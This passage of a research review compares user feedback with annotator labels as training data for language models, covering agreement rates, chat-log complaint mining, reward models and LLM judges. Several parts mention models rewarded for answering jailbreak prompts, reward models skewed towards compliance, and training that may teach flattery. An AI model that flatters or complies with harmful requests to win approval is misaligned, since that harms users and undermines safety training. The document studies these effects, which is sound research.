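Outside annotators often disagree with each other, and a gap between their judgments and users' judgments means little without knowing how much they disagree. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged which system the user would find more satisfying in each of 175 pairs of conversations. They agreed 47.4% of the time, or 65.1% excluding ties. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled every conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

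de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, watched how such labels come about. They gave 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data to 300 paid annotators, three to a pair, and blurred the text so that people had to uncover it with the mouse. Annotators often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected. Those who went back to re-read something agreed with each other more often. The blurring slows people down, so ordinary annotators may read differently, but carelessness is clearly not peculiar to unpaid users.

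Alpha in this study was 0.25, which means that two outside annotators choosing between two answers agreed about 62% of the time. They agreed 59% of the time with the original label, which came from the worker who had held the conversation. The annotators therefore agreed with that worker almost as often as with each other.

Two arena studies allow the same comparison with volunteer voters. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts rejudged pairs of answers that voters had compared, without seeing the models' names, and used a search engine to check the answers. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, three doctoral students rejudged 100 pairs.

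| Judgements compared | Outsider and the person who wrote the prompt | Two outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues, paid workers' chats | 59% | about 62% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, comparisons involving Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, comparisons involving GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |

Only the Llama comparisons show a large gap. *Chatbot Arena* attributes the shortfall in agreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which is plausible. But the experts were told to check facts and the voters were not, and people who share a criterion will agree more often whether or not the user cared about it.

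In the other rows, an outsider's label would differ from the user's on between a fifth and two-fifths of pairs, and two outsiders would disagree nearly as often. Most of the disagreement is between individuals, so a difference between users and annotators as groups will show up only in averages over many pairs. Some of those averages suggest that the groups broadly agree. *VisionArena* ranked models by 516 expert labels, and that ranking correlated at 0.87 with the voters' ranking. But two groups can rank models similarly and still prefer different answers on a particular task, such as writing a cover letter.

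### The same person asked twice

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though the second figure is based on 29 pairs and is hard to distinguish from chance. If participants had a real preference in every pair, 68% agreement would correspond to an attentiveness of about 0.6.

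These people were judging answers to their own questions, so knowing what they meant didn't guarantee a stable choice. The sample is very small (the margin of error is at least 11 points either way), and the researchers did not retest outsiders on the same pairs, so the result doesn't show that users are less consistent than annotators. Developers could still respond to it by asking how strong each preference is and giving slight ones less weight.

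In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from inconsistent ratings that many recorded preferences are not preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have shown that people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, whose participants scored models' answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a preference.

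They chose those cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. In PRISM, they report inconsistency in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs in their main analysis, but in 55% of 43,933 such pairs in a robustness check.

In the PluriHarms dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ones biased the verdicts towards leniency as well as adding noise.

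The figure concerns ratings of prompts, not choices between answers, so it does not imply that a fifth of preference labels are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across prompts on one theme, relative to that person's baseline. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones would also show some variation. A changed verdict is not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

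Their argument does suggest one advantage of user ratings. Users can ignore the thumbs buttons unless they have something to express, whereas annotators have to judge every item, including greetings that nobody has a view on. But voluntary ratings also introduce selection bias. Comparison mode loses part of the advantage because it prompts users to choose between answers they may not care about.

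Ratings can also become harsher over time even when the models stay the same, while comparisons seem more stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could prefer either answer, call a tie, or say that both were bad. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters they could follow for at least a month (imperfectly, by internet address), the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so the change wasn't only due to fussier new voters. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

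Voters apparently raised their standards as models improved, but still preferred the same answers. A thumbs-down from 2024 therefore reflects a slightly different standard from one given in 2023, and a developer who pools several years of ratings mixes these standards. Choices between two answers should stay comparable for longer. Chen and colleagues also found that the drift was largely common to all models, so a developer can correct for most of it by keeping some old models in the test for comparison. They had no data on paid annotators, whose standards might also rise or might be held steady by written guidelines.

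### What lay people missed

Some faults in an answer are hard to see even for a careful reader. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support, using Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. They focused on endorsement, which mostly means agreeing with the poster's account of why something happened or who was in the wrong. Across nearly 9,000 replies, LLM judges found that the friend version endorsed more than the default, while the therapist version endorsed less and did more to offer other ways of seeing the situation.

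In a preregistered study, 94 lay raters, all American adults, each read one post with its three replies and marked which behaviours they saw. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. Of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinical raters identified, the majority of lay raters caught 18, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters caught 86% of the instances of comforting. They seldom marked endorsement where both clinical raters found none, so they were overlooking endorsement rather than guessing.

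Their overall ratings did not show this difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend version 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist version 2.78, a gap well within the half-point margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. A developer who trained on those ratings would have little reason to prefer either version.

The clinically trained raters are an imperfect standard, since they agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40). Endorsement can also be right, for instance when someone really has been treated badly, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone. Because the lay raters were reading strangers' posts, the study shows the effect of lacking training, not of being personally involved. Crowdsourced labels usually come from people with no more training than these 94, so the study is as much a warning about ordinary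 annotators as about users. Annotators may still have an advantage because developers can hire clinicians for the job.

### Does knowing your own intent make you a better judge?

Users usually know what they wanted from an answer, while annotators have to guess. This is the common argument for preferring users' labels, but it also requires that users can tell whether an answer gives them what they wanted and that they take the trouble to check.

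The argument for relying on the user's judgment is strongest on matters of taste, where her reaction is what we want to measure. If she finds a tone grating, no outsider can correct her, though she may feel differently in three days. The argument is also strong where the right answer depends on context or a goal she hasn't stated, such as the job applicant's reason for keeping the paragraph about her career break. An annotator can't discover that reason by reading more carefully.

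Users' advantage over annotators is much weaker on facts. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and knowing what you asked doesn't help you notice a wrong date. Code is a mixed case that none of these studies tested separately. A user knows what her program is for and can run it, but she may choose an answer before running it, and she may miss a security hole even in a program that runs. Tests or an experienced reviewer would catch such problems better than either a user or a typical crowdworker. Users may be at a disadvantage in judging what is good for them in the long term. Someone who has just described a quarrel believes her own account of it and may well enjoy hearing it confirmed.

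Even when the user knows best, her click doesn't show why she chose an answer. The developer sees only that the applicant preferred the longer letter. If the conversation never mentions the employer's question about gaps, the model can't learn why the paragraph mattered. But from thousands of applicants, it can learn how often people who ask for a shorter letter want such a paragraph kept, which annotators could only guess. Users' private knowledge can therefore improve a model's default behaviour, but it can't teach the model to recognise an unusual need that nobody mentions. A follow-up message stating the reason would give the model more information.

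Disagreement between users and annotators also doesn't show whose labels would train the better model. Suppose they disagree on 250 of 1,000 pairs. If users picked the longer answer in 125 of those and annotators picked it in the other 125, their differences over length would cancel out, and models trained on the two sets should write at about the same length. If users picked the longer answer in 200 of the 250, the model trained on their labels would probably write longer answers. The agreement rate is 75% in both cases, and neither case shows whether the longer answers were better.

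## Training on feedback found in chat logs

Researchers have to train models to test whose judgements produce the better one. Academic groups don't have access to the ratings companies collect, so they have turned to public transcripts, mainly WildChat, and looked for reactions to the model's answers in users' next messages.

Most studies that train on these reactions report gains, but gains over an untrained model, or over a model tuned on labels from another language model, don't show an improvement over crowdsourced labels.

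### From a follow-up message to a training signal

To train on a message like the job applicant's "put back the part about my career break", a developer usually starts by having a language model read the conversation and decide whether the message reacts to the answer at all. The same model then classifies the reaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) borrows a scheme with one class for praise and four for complaints: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. The applicant is saying how to correct the answer. The developer then has to convert the message into a form that a training method can use, and the studies differ most in how they do this.

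Several studies turn this feedback into preference pairs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2026) used GPT-4o to search about 148,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. When a user complained, the answer that drew the complaint became the rejected answer in a pair. To produce the chosen answer, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, then wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions, along with a line telling it to be safe. This produced 20,281 pairs. The users never saw the chosen answers, so each pair combines a real user's complaint with GPT-4o's prediction of what would have satisfied that user.

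*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one, but takes the chosen answer from the model being trained. In each round, the model reads the whole conversation, including the complaint, and answers again. The chosen answers can therefore improve as the model does, and no stronger model has to write them.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite answers based on the user's complaint. They also summarised each user's past conversations into a short profile, or persona, and put it in the prompt during training. A second method used requests that drew no complaint. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and worst for a user with that persona.

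Other researchers turn each reaction into a score. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sorted WildChat follow-ups into rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4), and discarded those that fitted none of these. They trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 rated answers. For each answer it estimates the probability that the rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

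score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.85. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score is meant to have the same meaning across prompts, so a developer could discard every answer that scores below some level.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the classification. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often repair its answer once it has read the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only yes or no. The method computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original answer twice, with and without the objection in the prompt. The training signal for a token is

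A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

If the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.8 without the objection and 0.2 with it, A is log 0.25, or about −1.39, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of the word "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its A is +0.18 and training makes it slightly more likely. An unrelated follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so it should have little effect on training. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply, the method increases the hidden score that the user would give. If the user would score flattery highly, the model would presumably learn to flatter.

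### How much feedback there is, and how well programs find it

Estimates of how often WildChat users give feedback vary widely. Shi and colleagues found feedback in about 6% of utterances in multi-turn conversations. Peng and colleagues found it in about 18% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, and Jin and colleagues' counts work out to about 38% of follow-ups. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations themselves and marked 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%) as feedback.

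The small sample may explain part of that last figure, but the definition of feedback probably matters more. Liu and colleagues count a message such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies the first plot fell short. Under a stricter definition, it could instead be the next step in a task that is going well.

Across the studies, people complained far more often than they gave praise. In Peng and colleagues' sample, 17% of follow-ups were negative and 1% were positive. Feedback is also concentrated late in conversations. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts at the same request with some feedback. A training set built from complaints therefore over-represents people who stayed to complain and misses those who gave up after one bad answer.

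Programs that detect feedback in chat logs can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 109 conversations they had labelled turn by turn, 75 from Chatbot Arena and 34 from WildChat. Of the turns it flagged, 61% contained feedback (its precision), and it flagged 36% of the turns that contained feedback (its recall). Since 67% of all turns contained feedback, picking turns at random would have been slightly more precise. In another test, which separated praise, complaints and everything else, only 30% of the turns it marked as complaints were complaints. The averages in that test imply that at most about a quarter of turns contained feedback, which is hard to reconcile with 67%, so the exact figures are doubtful, though the detector looks weak in both tests.

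Stronger models may be better at identifying feedback. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between the experts.

Even correctly detected praise can be a bad training signal. Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts whose answers drew praise and 1,000 random prompts, and found that the first group was slightly more toxic. When they read the conversations, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In the arena conversations, many of the praised answers were to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewards all praised answers would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks.

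Complaints about refusals create the same problem, because some of those refusals were justified. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases among angry users' complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without that step, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test items where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on items where a helpful answer was right. A few hundred labels penalising justified refusals apparently made the reward model favour compliance almost regardless of the request.

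### What the gains were measured against

The table gives the comparison group for each study, and whether the amounts of data were equal.

| Study | Data from users | Compared with | Same amount of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 20,281 pairs | The untuned models, and the same models tuned on answers that GPT-4o wrote and judged | Yes, about 20,000 prompts each |
| Wang and colleagues | About 4,000 or 11,000 complaints | The untuned models, and two other self-training methods on the same conversations | Yes, in the smaller setting |
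| Jin and colleagues | Conversations from 1,268 users | The untuned model, and the same methods without the complaint or without the persona | The same source prompts |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 14,000 conversations | The same models before training | No other data |
| Peng and colleagues | 186,000 rated answers | Eight published reward models | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 20,000 conversations per condition | The untuned models, and the same models tuned on answers regenerated without the complaint | Yes |

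None of them trained one model on users' feedback and an otherwise identical model on crowdsourced labels.

Shi and colleagues come closest to directly comparing two sources of preference data. They tuned Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 on their own preference pairs, drawn from user feedback, and separately on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, for which a language model, GPT-4o, wrote two answers and picked the better one. When GPT-4o also wrote the chosen answers for the user data, the models tuned on that data scored higher in 8 of 12 comparisons across four standard measures. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, Phi 3 scored 34.9% with the user data and 32.5% with UltraFeedback, while Qwen 2 scored 39.4% with the user data and 40.6% with UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues overstate this fairly small and mixed advantage when they write that their data "consistently" performs better.

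Even that advantage may not come from the users' complaints. The WildFeedback prompts are real conversations that average 929 tokens, while those in UltraFeedback average 159. The pairs also differ, because WildFeedback takes the chosen answer from GPT-4o and the rejected one from an older ChatGPT model. The chosen answer would therefore usually be better even if the complaint had been misread. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers matters most in DPO, so the GPT-4o answers themselves could account for much of the gain over the untuned models. A researcher could isolate the effect of the complaints by building the same kind of pairs from randomly chosen conversations.

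Wang and colleagues also ran their method on both kinds of data. With WildFeedback, the best score on WildBench, a test made of hard requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for a 14-billion one. With UltraFeedback, the best scores were 50.9 and 59.3. Real users' complaints therefore worked slightly better than GPT-4's ratings for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. The method had a clearer advantage over rival methods, one of which, SPIN, left the models with WildBench scores well below those of the untuned versions. That result supports the method of building pairs but is weak evidence about whose judgements to use. On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's raw win rate rose by 9 points, about 5 of which came from a warm-up on 491 pairs in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the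 next.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. An LLM judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones by estimating how the user would rate them. The untuned Llama won 32.5% of the time, a version trained on answers rewritten without the complaint won 46.3%, and a version trained on answers rewritten using the complaint won 52.0%. The content of the feedback accounts for about 6 points of the roughly 20-point gain. On AlpacaEval 2 with the correction for length, the corresponding figures were 20.9%, 34.7% and 35.2%, so the content of the feedback added almost nothing there.

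Two features of the experiment make even those 6 points hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the transcripts with Llama's, to avoid training on another company's output, so the users had originally complained about different answers. They also used a reward model to discard low-quality pairs, which raised the gain over the untuned model on their user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4. If that reward model was trained on annotators' preferences, as many are, then annotators also contributed heavily to the result.

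As a check on the LLM judge, ten people each compared answers at 50 points in users' conversations. They preferred the two trained models' answers to the untuned Llama's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But they were reading other people's conversations, which makes them more like annotators than users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared four models before and after training. All four improved on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.9 to 8.2 points, and their scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same or rose slightly. One of the four, a version of the open model Olmo 3, had already been through DPO and still gained 1.4 points. This suggests that training on follow-up messages can improve a model further after ordinary preference training, at least with 14,000 conversations. The comparison doesn't show how much the models would have gained from the same number of conversations labelled by annotators,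 or from similar training with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations.

Peng and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that a reward model trained on users' reactions matches or beats conventional ones. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat all eight rivals on two tests. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is often longer or better presented, against 62.8% for the next best model. On a test of picking correct answers, it scored 65.6% against 64.4%. But seven of the eight rivals beat it on RewardBench, a widely used general test, where it scored 86.0% and the best rival scored 95.1%. On another benchmark, it came fifth of nine at predicting people's preferences. The model therefore did best on correctness and only moderately well on preference, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from the usual worries about users.

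The base model may explain some of this. Peng and colleagues built their reward model on Qwen3, while the others were built on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and InternLM2, ranged from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and used different training data. The same doubt applies to the results of tuning Llama-3.1-8B with these reward models. Tuning with Peng and colleagues' model raised its average score over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, and tuning with ArmoRM, one of the others, raised it to 60.4. To attribute the difference to user feedback, they would have needed to compare their model with one built on Qwen3 and trained on a similar number of annotators' labels.

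Two of the studies also varied the number of users while keeping the amount of data fixed. Peng and colleagues' reward models were more accurate when the data came from ten times as many people, and Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. Adding users also adds topics and ways of asking, so the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more varied tastes. Either way, a chatbot with millions of users has an advantage over a pool of 40 contractors, though a developer could get part of that advantage by giving the contractors prompts from many users.

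### When the content of a complaint helped and when it hurt

Liu and colleagues included a comparison with random conversations, which most of the other studies lack. They tested whether complaints improve training by identifying requests that the model handles badly and, separately, by indicating what a better answer would contain. For each condition, they took 20,000 conversations, had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the user's earlier message, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. They trained each model five times per condition and averaged the scores.

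In one condition, the conversations were random and GPT-4o-mini was given only the original message. In another, the detector had found a complaint in each conversation, but GPT-4o-mini was still given only the original message. In the last, it was also given the old answer and the complaint. Liu and colleagues added a simpler baseline that used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, without any new answers.

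They tested the models on 500 questions from WildBench and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote to test language models. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results for WildChat.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.29 | 11.72 |
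| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| New answers, conversations with a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini. Training on random conversations, which involve no feedback, raised its WildBench score by 75 points. A study that compared only the table's last row with its first would have reported a 51-point gain and could have attributed it to user feedback.

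Choosing conversations that contained a complaint made little difference. It slightly raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, slightly lowered Mistral's, and improved neither model's score on WildBench. Using the content of the complaint had larger effects, in opposite directions on the two tests. Compared with new answers to random conversations, it raised Vicuna's score from 6.19 to 6.86 on MT-Bench and lowered Mistral's from 56.16 to 31.80 on WildBench. With conversations from the arena, using the complaint's content again lowered both models' WildBench scores, by 4 and 7.5 points compared with ignoring it. On MT-Bench, it raised Vicuna's score slightly and left Mistral's unchanged.

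Liu and colleagues suggest that the form of the questions explains the split. The WildBench questions are about five times as long as those on MT-Bench and spell out what the user wants. A model tuned on complaint-based answers learns to supply things the user hasn't asked for yet. For example, training on the applicant's complaint would pair a request for a shorter letter with an answer that keeps the career break. This habit could help when a request is vague, but when a user has given detailed instructions, acting on unstated wishes can mean departing from those instructions.

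Poor detection is another possible cause. The detector did badly on the hand-labelled conversations, so many of the "complaints" it found in the 20,000 conversations may have been new requests. For example, if a user asked for a summary and then asked for it in Spanish, the detector could have mistaken the second request for a complaint. GPT-4o-mini would then have written a Spanish summary as the answer to the first request, which never mentioned Spanish. Tuning on such answers would damage a model's ability to follow instructions, and the damage would show more on long, precise questions than on short ones. Liu and colleagues did not train on hand-checked complaints, so their results can't separate this explanation from their own. They also did not compare their method with training on paid annotators' labels, so the study shows that one way of using complaints can do harm, but not that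 annotators' labels would have done better.

Jin and colleagues found that using the complaint helped, and their filtering may explain why their result differs. Their judge was also given the rest of the user's conversation and history, while WildBench tests a model on questions from other users. And they used DPO, so their model learned from the difference between a bad answer and its repaired version, whereas Liu and colleagues' models learned only to imitate the repaired version.

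### Can an LLM judge see what the user wanted?

In September 2026, the group whose classification scheme Liu and colleagues had borrowed published a reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback does improve answers but looks useless because LLM judges overlook the improvements.

In their main experiment, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert a small error into each in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. For instance, it might swap cause and effect, or delete the condition that stops a database command from erasing everything. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a user's complaint that explained how to fix each error. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer with and without the complaint, and a stronger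 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the planted error was gone.

Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed about four-fifths with the complaint and under half without it. Less informative complaints also helped. Naming the problem without a solution raised Gemini's rate by about 6 points and Qwen's by about 17. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised them by about 3 and 10 points.

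Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two improved versions of each answer without seeing the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it picked the version written without the complaint 37.8% of the time and the one written with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Some of those choices were reasonable, because both versions had often fixed the error. But in 205 cases only the version written with the complaint had fixed it, and the judge picked that version just 54.6% of the time. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed version in 80.9% of 574 such cases.

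The judge could detect the planted errors when nothing else differed. It chose the original o3 answers over the faulty copies, which were identical except for the error, at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when the two versions also differed in wording and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often and content less often, and they conclude that the judge favoured the changes in style.

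They also think that models have trouble judging revisions of errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the correct one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. The second group of errors may just be harder for everyone. But if the pattern holds more widely, LLM judges will be least reliable where users know something that models don't.

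Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Using the complaint raised the share of revisions that addressed it from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. When only the revision that used the complaint addressed it, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

These real-world figures are weaker evidence than the ones from planted errors. A revision counted as a success if it did what the complaint asked, and a model that has read the complaint will do that more often than one that hasn't. The success rates also came from an LLM, which agreed well with human checkers on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other version of a real answer, because a revision can satisfy a complaint and still be worse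 overall.

The experiments give good reason to distrust studies in which a judge compares two rewrites without knowing what the user said. Shi and colleagues also found in 2024 that GPT-4o often failed to prefer the answers written to suit the user until they gave it a checklist of that user's wishes. Human annotators may share this weakness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the long revisions too difficult for people to compare reliably, so they did not check the judge's choices. A crowdworker labelling such a pair wouldn't see the user's complaint either.

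The reply answers only part of Liu and colleagues' paper. They had also compared rewrites directly, using a reward model, before they trained anything. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in 19% of arena cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, those figures rose to 48% and 44%. Hiding the complaint had therefore made the rewrites look far worse than they were, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but even with the complaint included, the reward model scored them higher in less than half of cases.

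The training results are harder to attribute to errors by the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, though they expect their findings to carry over to training. On MT-Bench and WildBench, the models answered new questions, so there was no earlier complaint for the judge to miss. GPT-4 might still have undervalued some habit that users like, but it scored both benchmarks, and the same training raised Vicuna's and Mistral's scores on MT-Bench while lowering them on WildBench. A general bias against models trained on feedback would not produce that pattern.

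The WildBench result may have more to do with individual users' preferences in the training data than with the judge's blind spots. Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected one person's wishes, such as that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without that filter, so their models may have learned to apply one user's wishes to everyone.

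## Training on votes and ratings: comparisons across preference datasets

A vote between two answers needs less interpretation than a complaint in a chat log, so explicit judgements should allow a cleaner test. Ideally, a researcher would have both the user who wrote the prompt and an annotator judge every pair of answers, then train the same base model on each set of judgements. No experiment with matched prompts and answers has been found. Cai and Li only simulated their users, and Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting transfer to a model's eventual users.

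The nearest substitute is a comparison of existing datasets. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned the same model separately on 14 of them, including arena votes, forum votes and crowdsourced labels.

### One model and fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, on each dataset separately. They scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows four of the categories and the average of all six. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and HelpSteer is an early NVIDIA dataset.

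| Training data | Who judged | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Arena visitors | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Arena visitors | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange voters | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
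| StackExchange | Stack Exchange voters | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |

The crowdsourced labels produced the highest overall average, while the arena votes left the model worse than before. But the 2023 arena votes lowered the model's score only on safety. With safety excluded, they would have the highest average in the table, 52.2 compared with 51.1 for both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. Both sets of arena votes raised instruction following by more than 6 points, while the crowdsourced labels raised it by about 1. This is roughly what we would expect if arena visitors reward answers that do what they asked and care less about harm.

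Ivison and colleagues report one score per dataset without uncertainty intervals, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. They also chose their training settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which could slightly favour those datasets. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, had the highest average score of the 14 datasets (61.0), above every dataset of human preferences.

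Forum votes come mostly from readers who didn't ask the question, and they rate answers that people wrote. Like users' clicks, these votes are abundant and unpaid, but they don't reflect a user's knowledge of what she wanted from a model. They are therefore neither preference data from a model's users nor crowdsourced labels.

### Why arena votes hurt safety

Ivison and colleagues suggest that arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people in arena conversations praised answers to jailbreak prompts. But the safety score averages two tests. One counts toxic answers to prompts designed to provoke them, and the other checks whether the model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. The combined score doesn't show whether a model lost points by writing toxic text or by refusing too rarely.

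The size of the loss depends partly on the training method. Ivison and colleagues also used the 2023 arena votes to train a reward model, then tuned Tülu 2 against it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Safety fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as under DPO, possibly because DPO pushes the model towards the winning answers, which came from other developers' models, while PPO works with answers that the model generates during training.

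The prompts probably contribute as well. Ivison and colleagues trained separate models on parts of UltraFeedback with different prompt sources, all judged by GPT-4. The part with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public, gave the lowest safety score of the six sources (87.5) and the highest score for instruction following (50.3). A part of similar size with prompts from academic tasks scored 91.3 and 48.9. Real users' prompts therefore moved the model in the same direction as arena votes, even though no users judged the answers. The effect on safety was much smaller, about 4 points compared with 24 for the arena data, so most of that loss came from the votes, the answers or both.

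The instructions also differed. Anthropic asked its workers to look for harmful answers, but the arena doesn't ask its visitors to do this. Annotators without that instruction might have voted much like the arena's visitors.

### Differences within each source

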